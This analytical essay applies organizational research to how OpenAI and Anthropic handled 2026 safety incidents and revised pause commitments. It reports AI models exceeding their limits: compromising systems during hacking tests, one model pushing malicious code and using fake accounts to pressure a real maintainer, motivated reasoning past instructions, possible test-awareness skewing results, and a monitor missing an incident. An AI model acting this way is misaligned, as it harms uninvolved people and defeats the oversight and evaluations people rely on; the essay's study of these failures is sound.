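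OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when staff used the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. An engineer could conclude that ordinary safeguards, properly applied, would have prevented most of the trouble. Mowshowitz could reply that a model is still misaligned if it behaves only with safeguards, and that the safeguards might fail with a more capable model. Both interpretations fit the result, and choosing between them depends on how well such safeguards will work as models improve.

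Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make nearly the opposite criticism. They think talk of misaligned agents draws attention away from the managers who set up the tests and let them continue, and may even give the company a legal defense. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning failures of ordinary safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. Their timeline covers 64 days, from the first observation in May to July 29, when OpenAI found a last copy of the main model still running. The company had begun shutting that model down only on July 23, three days after linking it to the break-in.

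Their point about managers is persuasive, since people decided to restart the tests. But an investigator who looks only at those decisions could miss a problem in the training that would remain under different managers. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both causes, saying that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected and that there were things it could improve internally.

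### Was "security" a reasonable label?

On July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of a shared service. Almost any security team would have called this a security incident, and it would have been reckless to wait for a theory of the models' behavior before taking the service offline. The label was also reasonable on July 21, when another company needed to know quickly which of its systems and credentials were affected.

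The label "security incident" was correct but left out half the problem, unlike GM's "customer convenience", which was wrong from the beginning. Using it as the only label became harder to defend once staff considered restarting the tests, although leaders who did not know what the message board meant may have chosen sensibly from the facts they had. A practical safeguard would be to have someone reconsider the label before a stopped activity resumes.

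### How well does prediction 2 hold up?

OpenAI's early responses fit the prediction. Staff repaired the compromised service within days. The message board raised questions about how the company was training its models, but it prompted no reported decision in May. The company also acted quickly in the GPT-4o case once it could treat the problem as a faulty release and restore the old version.

The August training pauses count against a strong version of the prediction, because they followed a finding that raised doubts about OpenAI's development plans. But OpenAI was slower to pause training than to make the July repair, and it used part of the time for familiar work, such as strengthening and testing its security. The pauses also followed public harm to another company, which may have influenced OpenAI more than any label did.

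As with prediction 1, the findings that got a fast response were usually also the clearer or more damaging ones. OpenAI made repairs first and turned to questions about training later, as predicted, but these cases do not show that the label caused the delay.

A better test may now be possible, because on September 16 OpenAI created a routine for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a case, and that staff who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. It disclosed six older cases the same day, the earliest from the previous October. If similar cases now come out within days, the lack of a routine probably caused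 much of the earlier delay. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, go on a slower track, so researchers would also need to check how many awkward findings are placed there.

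## How does a company's view of itself affect the evidence it accepts?

People who choose a label for a finding also have a view of what kind of company they work for. Organizational identity is what members and outsiders consider central and lasting about an organization. Staff who believe their company is unusually careful may quickly accept that a rival's model is dangerous but ask for more proof when the model is their own. This concern underlies prediction 3, that developers reinterpret findings that contradict their view of themselves.

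### A memory-card maker and a bus terminal

In *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* (2009), Mary Tripsas, who co-wrote the Polaroid study, followed a firm that sold memory cards for digital cameras and came to call itself "The Digital Photography Company". An identity like this comes with norms, which are shared beliefs about what such a company can legitimately do. Tripsas calls a technology that falls outside these norms "identity-challenging". For this firm it was the USB flash drive, which stores data on the same kind of chip as a memory card but has nothing to do with photography.

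The firm's identity slowed its response at two stages. At first, staff noticed and interpreted outside events in ways that suited a photography company, so they were slow to see an opportunity elsewhere. When managers later tried to change the identity, they also had to change the firm's routines and outsiders' expectations. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the delay, since the firm already worked with the necessary chips. But a study of one firm can only show how identity might cause inertia, not how often it does.

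*Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), by Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich, examines a case in which an organization's identity eventually led it to act. In the 1980s, growing numbers of homeless people were sheltering in buildings run by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which operates airports, bridges and a large bus terminal in Manhattan. Dutton and Dukerich used interviews with 25 employees, internal documents and press coverage to trace how the Port Authority's managers interpreted the issue from 1982 to early 1989.

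Employees most often described the Port Authority as a professional organization with technical expertise, and they thought it poorly suited to social services. At first, managers left homelessness to the police. Even after they recognized it as a problem for the whole organization, they insisted they were not in the social service business. Press criticism made the Port Authority look callous and badly run, which hurt employees who thought of it as ethical and first-class. By the end of the decade, the Port Authority was helping to provide drop-in centers and quietly urging others to do more.

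The identity that had delayed a response later helped to produce one, once employees believed that outsiders saw the organization differently than they did. The organization also had ordinary business reasons to respond, because travelers avoid a terminal that feels unsafe, and the study cannot separate these two influences.

Identity may also be less lasting than its definition implies. *Organizational Identity, Image and Adaptive Instability* (2000), co-written by the former Ford recall coordinator Dennis Gioia, argues that an organization's identity keeps shifting in response to its image, and that this instability helps the organization change. A developer could therefore keep calling itself careful while gradually revising what "careful" requires. That flexibility would help a company lower its standards as much as it would help it learn from an incident.

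### Looking for danger and admitting fault

Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company, and outsiders know it by that claim even when they doubt it. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls it the industry's "self-appointed safety leader". A company with that identity is expected to test its models hard and publish bad results, so Anthropic's staff should look for danger more thoroughly than staff at a company with other priorities.

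Staff at a company that sees itself as careful may find it harder to accept that the company acted unsafely than that its model is dangerous. A dangerous model supports their belief that AI needs careful people working on it, while a careless decision by those people suggests that the company isn't what it claims to be. If identity works this way, Anthropic is likely to be candid about its models' faults and more defensive about its managers' choices.

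There is good evidence that Anthropic looks hard for security incidents involving its own models. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

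Identity is only part of the explanation. Anthropic published its first findings nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so its rival's trouble may well have prompted the search. The fourth incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic prides itself on noticing such things. Staff found it while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the outside organization that had also examined OpenAI's agents. Anthropic also used its own model to look for misconduct by its models, a method that may miss whatever the model does not recognize as misconduct.

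Still, nobody appears to have required a search of that size. Anthropic also gave METR fairly generous terms for an independent investigation, agreeing to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with the investigators. OpenAI had limited its outside reviewers to one week.

### Two accounts of the UK test

A harder test of Anthropic's self-image came from outside the company. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of several models that had internet access and some safeguards turned off. Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

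The institute disclosed the incident on August 4. In its first statement, Anthropic said the incident called for wider discussion of how to test increasingly capable agents without causing harm, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This presented the incident as a problem of test design, a comfortable interpretation for the company that trained the model.

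It was also a defensible one at the time. The institute had chosen to connect the models to the internet, and The Record quotes it as asking for the incident to "be interpreted with caution and nuance". Some of the test's instructions also mistakenly ruled out the route to the intended solution. The institute's researchers did not yet know whether the model had mistaken real people for part of a fictional exercise. If it had, the people who built the test would bear much of the blame.

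On October 23 the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis. The institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether an honest misunderstanding could explain what had happened. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. Up to 16 edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

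After about four edits, when researchers asked the model separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They concluded that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

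Anthropic's own analysis gave little support for blaming the test alone. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs, and examines what those actions reveal about the model's alignment. Anthropic had also found, in an earlier incident of its own, that the model's reasoning leaned toward treating targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic said its monitor would probably have missed that earlier incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

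The table shows how the two organizations had answered the main questions by October. The institute's counts come from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the two analyses and reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined.

| Question | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How often did it happen? | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs of seven models, 17 of them by Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs |
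| How serious was it? | A serious incident, with no real-world harm | About as serious as an incident it had disclosed in September |
| Why did newer models behave better? | Better alignment or greater awareness of being tested; the evidence cannot separate them | Better alignment training may have contributed |

The main disagreement is in the last row. The institute built 100 simulations resembling the incident and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. People at Anthropic would like to read these figures as proof that the company's training had improved.

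However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one, so Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

The disagreement fits prediction 3, because the company gives more weight than the outside evaluator to the explanation that flatters it. But the difference is small, and Anthropic may have had a better reason than pride, since it knows how it trained the newer models and the institute says it lacks information about the training. Anthropic also suggested only that better training may have contributed, which is compatible with the institute's doubts.

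The institute also has an image to protect, because it ran the test in which the incident occurred. A report that concentrates on the model's alignment draws some attention away from the people who left the internet connection open. To its credit, the institute insists that evaluators must build tests that prevent models from causing harm, whatever their intentions. The two analyses are not fully independent, since the teams discussed their findings with each other before publishing. Those discussions may have made Anthropic more candid than it would have been alone. METR is also due to review the incident, and may be better placed to notice anything that suited both organizations.

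The incident is therefore fairly clear evidence that Anthropic can accept unwelcome findings about its models. Its first public reaction focused on the test, but within 80 days it had accepted most of the finding in terms close to the evaluator's own. This counts against a strong version of prediction 3. The incident is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic can accept evidence against its own decisions, because it happened in someone else's test.

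### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics challenged those decisions on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized, says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories say Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

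*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three grounds that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gave for criticizing the company. The company presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about it. In February it weakened its safety framework by dropping unilateral commitments to pause. In the center's view, it also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

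Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24. They included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants development to go faster. Because the signatories are so varied, the statement is hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint. But people can sign a short text for different reasons, and some signatories run technology companies with commercial interests of their own. None of the three grounds concerns a test result or an incident, so the statement is evidence about Anthropic's strategy and promises rather than about how its models behave.

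The signatories single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They don't say it is more dangerous than its rivals, which they describe as being in the same race. A company with this image may therefore suffer more for the same conduct, especially in the week of a share offering that raised more than $81 billion. That gives its leaders a financial reason to resist the charge, whether or not it also hurts their view of themselves. The two motives would look much alike from outside.

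Anthropic had already answered the main charge in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. There, the company calls its strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the field to others. This is a serious argument and could be right, because a company that stops alone may achieve nothing if rivals who care less about the risks take its place.

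The problem with this argument is that both frightening and reassuring evidence support continuing. If AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected, it becomes more important for careful people to lead. The argument can fail only if the supposedly careful developers are not careful, or if the harm from their speeding up the race outweighs the benefit of their care. A company that sees itself as safety-focused would find those conclusions hardest to accept. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, made a similar point when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

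An outsider could find out whether Anthropic's leaders hold the belief in this closed form by asking what would change their minds. The leaders are treating their participation as a bet that could turn out to be wrong if they can name a result that would show it to be harmful and then look for that result, but as part of who they are if they can't name one.

### What OpenAI's self-image lets it admit

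OpenAI also says its mission is to make advanced AI benefit everyone, so safety is part of its identity too. But it calls itself a research *and deployment* company, and it gives deployment a large role in keeping AI safe. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it recalls treating its early model GPT-2 with great caution relative to the model's apparent abilities. It now expects gradual progress and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

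A company that thinks this way can admit mistakes without much threat to its identity, because it expects to learn from them. OpenAI admitted mistakes after both the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in. The same expectation should make it harder for such a company to accept that some systems are too dangerous to learn about by using them. OpenAI's release of Astra while the question about monitoring was still open fits this prediction. The training pause it announced in August fits less well, because OpenAI stopped work before it had learned what it wanted to know.

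Anthropic and OpenAI have handled the search for past incidents similarly. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' past activity, although it doesn't present itself as *the* safety company. Public embarrassment and pressure from regulators can evidently produce a wide search even without a distinctive identity. Anthropic's looser terms for METR are better evidence that its identity makes some difference, though a single contract is limited evidence.

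Prediction 3 thus fits poorly with how Anthropic treated the evidence about Mythos 5, and somewhat better with how each company justifies its strategy. Each has a theory of why its own work makes AI safer, and can use that theory to interpret an incident as another reason to continue. We can't yet say that either company demands stronger proof of unwelcome findings than of welcome ones, because neither publishes the standard it applied before it saw the results.

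### Who leaves, and what they say

A company's identity also affects who works there. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition: people are attracted to organizations that seem to share their values, organizations select applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time this makes an organization's people more alike, even if no manager intends it, and Schneider warned that such an organization may struggle to notice when it needs to change. He and his colleagues later tested part of the idea on about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. They found that managers at the same organization tended to have similar personalities, though that does not guarantee similar opinions about risk.

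AI developers have sorted their staff by outlook from the start. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, moved there in 2024 after criticizing OpenAI's priorities. Moves like these may leave one company with fewer internal critics and the other with more people who already agree with it.

Several people left developers in 2026 with public explanations:

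- Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February. In an open letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organization, to let values govern actions.
- Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on early safety policies at OpenAI, left the same month because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had confided in the chatbot, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them.
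- Jacob Coxon announced on September 9 that he had left Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe the surge of public attention that followed.

Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also told The Verge in February that the company neglected safety. They spoke anonymously and may not have worked on safety themselves.

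These people had different complaints. Sharma wrote about values under pressure, Hitzig wrote about a business model, and Coxon objected to the danger of the technology itself. Perhaps the only thing they had in common was that they no longer believed staying was the best way to act on their concerns.

Coxon's departure shows how Schneider's cycle could work at a company where nearly everyone worries about AI. Evan Hubinger, who has also warned of extinction, still leads part of Anthropic's research, so the company does not seem to lose everyone who is alarmed. It is more likely to lose those who conclude that it should not be building such systems at all. The remaining staff could then increasingly agree both that the danger is great and that Anthropic is right to continue. An outsider who measured only how worried they were would miss this narrowing of opinion.

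That is still an inference from a few people, and those who leave are a poor sample of a workforce. A researcher who resigns in protest may write a public letter, while one who leaves for a better salary or to care for a parent usually doesn't, so public explanations make resignations over conscience look more common than they are. Former employees may also make their motives sound nobler than they were, or say less than they know because of confidentiality agreements. And a company that tolerates argument may keep its well-known critics, while one that punishes it may have few public resignations because people are afraid.

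Counting resignations tells us little unless we also know how many safety staff a company employs, how many leave in an ordinary year and who replaces them. Researchers could test whether departures are making staff opinion more uniform by asking the same staff every year whether they would support a pause, then comparing the answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed.

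## When do leaders commit more after bad news?

Staff who lose faith in a developer's course can resign, but the leaders who chose it would have to admit that they were wrong. Some leaders respond to bad news with escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested in it. Prediction 4, that leaders responsible for a program continue it longer after bad results, is based on this pattern.

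### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on escalation in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling income. The directors had an extra $10 million for research and development, which could go to only one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half of the students chose the division themselves, while the others learned that another executive had chosen it.

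The story then jumped forward five years. Half of the students in each group read that the chosen division had begun to make a profit while the other kept losing money, and half read the opposite. Each student divided another $20 million between the divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | The division did well | The division did badly |
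|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Another executive | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Putting more money into a struggling division can be reasonable, since it may need the money more. The evidence for escalation therefore comes from comparing the two groups of students who saw a division fail. Both had the same financial figures, but those who had chosen the division gave it about $3.6 million more than those who had inherited it. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a failure try to prove that their original decision was right.

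### Does the effect replicate?

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's task to 365 Polish speakers. Their participants gave more money to divisions that had done well, and it made almost no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. Staw's students had also briefly justified that choice in writing, a step the researchers left out because they considered it a distraction from the main hypothesis. But if people escalate to justify themselves, writing a justification may be part of what makes them feel responsible.

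Other attempts have also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite one study that found escalation in simulated management decisions, another that found none in marketing decisions, and a third that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data so they could not adjust the analysis to get a result.

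There is better evidence that some people let sunk costs, meaning money or effort they cannot recover, influence their decisions. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery and could then exchange it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

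Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles (2012) combined more than 160 studies of escalation in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning up the big muddy*, and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Evidence about who is most prone to escalate is much less consistent. Ronayne and colleagues found that people's tendency to stop and reflect helped explain whether they honored sunk costs, but Białek and colleagues found that neither reflection nor skill with numbers predicted escalation.

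Past spending therefore probably affects some decisions. That is not enough to support Prediction 4, which concerns the effect of a leader's *responsibility* for the spending. Researchers have found this part of Staw's result the hardest to repeat.

### When is it right to continue?

Suppose a developer has spent 8 on a model and needs to spend 2 more to finish it. (The unit could be $100 million.) If the model succeeds, it will bring in 10, and if it fails, nothing. With a chance of success *p*, the expected gain from finishing, compared with stopping now, is

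*10p − 2*

The calculation leaves out the 8 already spent because the developer has lost it either way. At a 60% chance of success, the expected return is 6, so spending the remaining 2 to finish gains 4. Safety evidence then cuts the chance to 15%, perhaps because the company may never be able to release the model. The expected return falls to 1.5, which is less than the 2 still to be spent, so the developer should stop. The break-even chance is 20%. A leader who agrees with these figures but continues because the company has already spent 8 is escalating.

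By the same formula, some leaders who look stubborn are right to continue. At a 60% chance of success, the project as a whole is a bad one, because 10 is spent for an expected return of 6, but finishing it is still right. If the evidence had cut the chance only to 30%, finishing would still have had an expected gain of 1. Continuing after bad news therefore does not by itself show escalation.

The calculation so far leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the chance of success stays at 60%, but the evidence shows a 5% chance that the finished model will do harm worth 100 to people outside the company. The expected harm is then 5. If the company pays for none of it, the company still gains 4 by finishing, but the combined result for everyone, including the company, is a loss of 1. Stopping becomes more profitable for the company only if it expects to pay for more than 80% of the harm.

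Rivals can change the answer again. If the developer stops and a rival then builds a similar model with a 4% chance of the same harm, finishing would have raised the chance of that harm by only one percentage point.

| Situation | Expected gain to the company from finishing | Expected gain including harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of success, no harm | 4 | 4 |
| 15% chance of success, no harm | −0.5 | −0.5 |
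| 60% chance of success, 5% chance of harm | 4 | −1 |
| The same, but a rival would create a 4% chance of harm anyway | 4 | 3 |

The second row is the only one in which a leader acting in the company's interest would have to be biased to continue. In the third, an unbiased leader who cared only about the company would finish the model and leave others with the harm. In the last row, even an altruist might finish it, depending on an estimate of what the rival would do. In this example, any estimate above 1% is enough to justify finishing. Nobody can check the estimate in advance, and a leader who wants to continue has a motive to set it high.

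### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic made an argument much like the one in the last row of the table when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on February 24, 2026. When the company published the first version in September 2023, it explained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

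Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless the company has adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, which include the more demanding safeguards, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

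| Situation | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot yet meet the required security standard | Use equivalent interim measures, and pause training of equally or more capable models | No general commitment to pause |
| A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic follows its own plan and treats stronger safeguards as recommendations |
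| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | No special rule | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |

The 2025 version already had an escape clause, in a footnote. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organization GovAI, that the clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version extended it to any rival that crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic started with strict requirements that it could loosen if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful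 or far behind. The revision did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

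Anthropic also admitted in the announcement that the thresholds had been harder to use than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards anyway, but it concluded that evidence this unclear would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

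Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause or near-pause, possibly lasting years. Everyone involved therefore knew, he writes, that declaring that a model had reached a threshold could badly damage the company. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

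Critics thought Anthropic was breaking its word just as keeping it was about to become difficult. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think such commitments from any developer are worthless. One critic in LessWrong's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that the company was responsible for that impression.

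### Was it escalation?

Whether Anthropic escalated its commitment depends on which course of action one means. It did not do so with the policy. Karnofsky had helped the research organization METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, but he began pushing for this change in February 2025, after deciding that parts of the original design did not work. He abandoned a design he had promoted, which is the opposite of what Staw's students did.

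The case for escalation is stronger if the course of action is building ever more capable models. Anthropic set itself a limit, then removed it before reaching it. The company's published reasons all concern future consequences, such as what rivals would do, rather than past spending. But this is weak evidence against escalation, because people who escalate rarely give past spending as their reason. Staw detected escalation by comparing people who had made the first decision with people who had not.

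We can make a rough version of that comparison here. Williams and Freund had not built Anthropic's models. Their first reaction to the revision was rather negative, but after studying it more closely, they concluded that honesty about real constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Safety also had no past decisions at Anthropic to defend, and they were much more critical. Since outsiders disagree about the revision, Anthropic's leaders could have reached their conclusion without any need to justify themselves.

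The argument about rivals is also older than most of the investment. Karnofsky quotes METR's 2023 introduction to these policies, in which METR accepted that a careful developer might continue if others were racing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The new policy replaces this warning with a regular Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains the dangers and why it thinks continuing is justified. Karnofsky doubts that a warning would have worked while the evidence remained unclear. Williams and Freund reply that a report conceding unacceptable risk will not provoke the same reaction as a pause.

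The revision was therefore probably a reasoned response to rivals that Anthropic did not expect to pause, and one that also suited its business. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". There is little direct evidence of escalation in the strict sense.

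Anthropic based its response on a forecast, acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, which showed that a rival would sometimes stop without a law requiring it. Such a short pause is weak evidence of whether anyone would stop for years. Anthropic had issued three more versions of its policy by the end of May, and the sentence about not committing unilaterally was still there in August.

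### Computing contracts and promises to investors

Developers commit money long before they know what their tests will show. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from its Azure cloud service. A year later, Anthropic's $81 billion share offering brought in investors who expect the company to grow.

A signed contract can change the right decision even for a leader with no bias. In the worked example, the developer should have stopped because it needed to spend 2 more for an expected return of 1.5. Suppose it owes half of that 2 under a computing contract whether or not it finishes the model. Stopping now saves only 1, so the same evidence favors finishing, with an expected gain of 0.5. The break-even chance of success falls from 20% to 10%.

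This effect is smaller if the company can sell the capacity or use it for something else. If it could sell its unwanted share for 0.8, stopping would save 1.8 and would again be the better choice. A developer can also use the computers to serve customers or run safety research. A large contract therefore gives leaders a strong reason to keep the computers busy, but a weaker reason to continue training a particular model.

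Promises to investors put pressure on leaders through reputation as well as money. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants to test whether people see escalating commitment to a failing plan as a sign of good character. They found that people place more trust in decision-makers who escalate than in those who back out, and that this trust is partly deserved, because people who escalate also behave in a more trustworthy way. A chief executive who abandons a plan announced to shareholders may therefore lose people's trust, even if abandoning it is right.

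Economists could reasonably treat the penalties for breaking a contract and the loss of investors' trust as incentives, because a rational leader should count future losses. Sunk costs have already been spent, so a rational leader should ignore them. When a company with huge contracts continues after bad news, outsiders usually can't tell whether future losses or sunk costs influenced its leaders.

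In Anthropic's case, Karnofsky began pushing for the revision nine months before Microsoft announced its contract, so that contract did not start the process. It could still have made other leaders readier to approve the result, and Anthropic had earlier investors and suppliers to consider. A better test than timing would compare executives who inherit contracts with the people who signed them. The successors should continue about as often as their predecessors if incentives explain why companies continue, but should stop sooner if leaders continue in order to justify their own decisions.

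### What reduces escalation

Experiments offer some support for two remedies, both of which developers already use in some form. One is to decide in advance when to reconsider. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger et al., 2017) reports three experiments, one with an established escalation task and two with a task based on poker. Participants who made a plan to think carefully at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course, even though the plan did not tell them to stop. The researchers had expected the plan to make people pay more attention to new information.

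A safety framework with thresholds is also a plan made in advance, but in Karnofsky's account it faces a difficulty that the experiments did not. In a laboratory, the researcher tells participants that their investment has failed, whereas at a developer, the people who would suffer from a pause help decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The harsher the consequences of finding that it has, the more reason they have to avoid that finding, so a strict limit can make a clear result less likely even though it can prevent escalation after one.

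Anthropic sometimes resisted this pressure. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards when it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could do so without stopping its work. A milder rule, closer to the one in the poker experiments, would require leaders to decide again when a particular result appears, without setting the decision in advance. Leaders would have less reason to deny the result, but they would also be freer to continue.

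The other remedy is to have a different person make the later decision. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation, in line with Staw's original result. But its own experiments found that a new decision-maker who feels connected to the first may escalate on that person's behalf. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists a mixed outcome for a 2022 test of this remedy by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt.

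Anthropic's revision shows how hard it is to find someone separate from the original decision. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. But he had helped invent this kind of policy, and he joined a company whose leaders had already chosen its strategy. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose any change to it. The board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

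The new policy also has outside experts review some Risk Reports. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a model, and Anthropic is required to use them only when a model is highly capable and the company has removed a significant part of the public report. Karnofsky writes that the company wants to begin regular reviews before it has to, but has little experience with them and few suitable reviewers. Williams and Freund think Anthropic will largely be evaluating its own work for now.

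### Founders and newcomers

Nobody has published a comparison of how founders and newcomers at an AI developer respond to the same bad results, and the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI gives prediction 4 little support.

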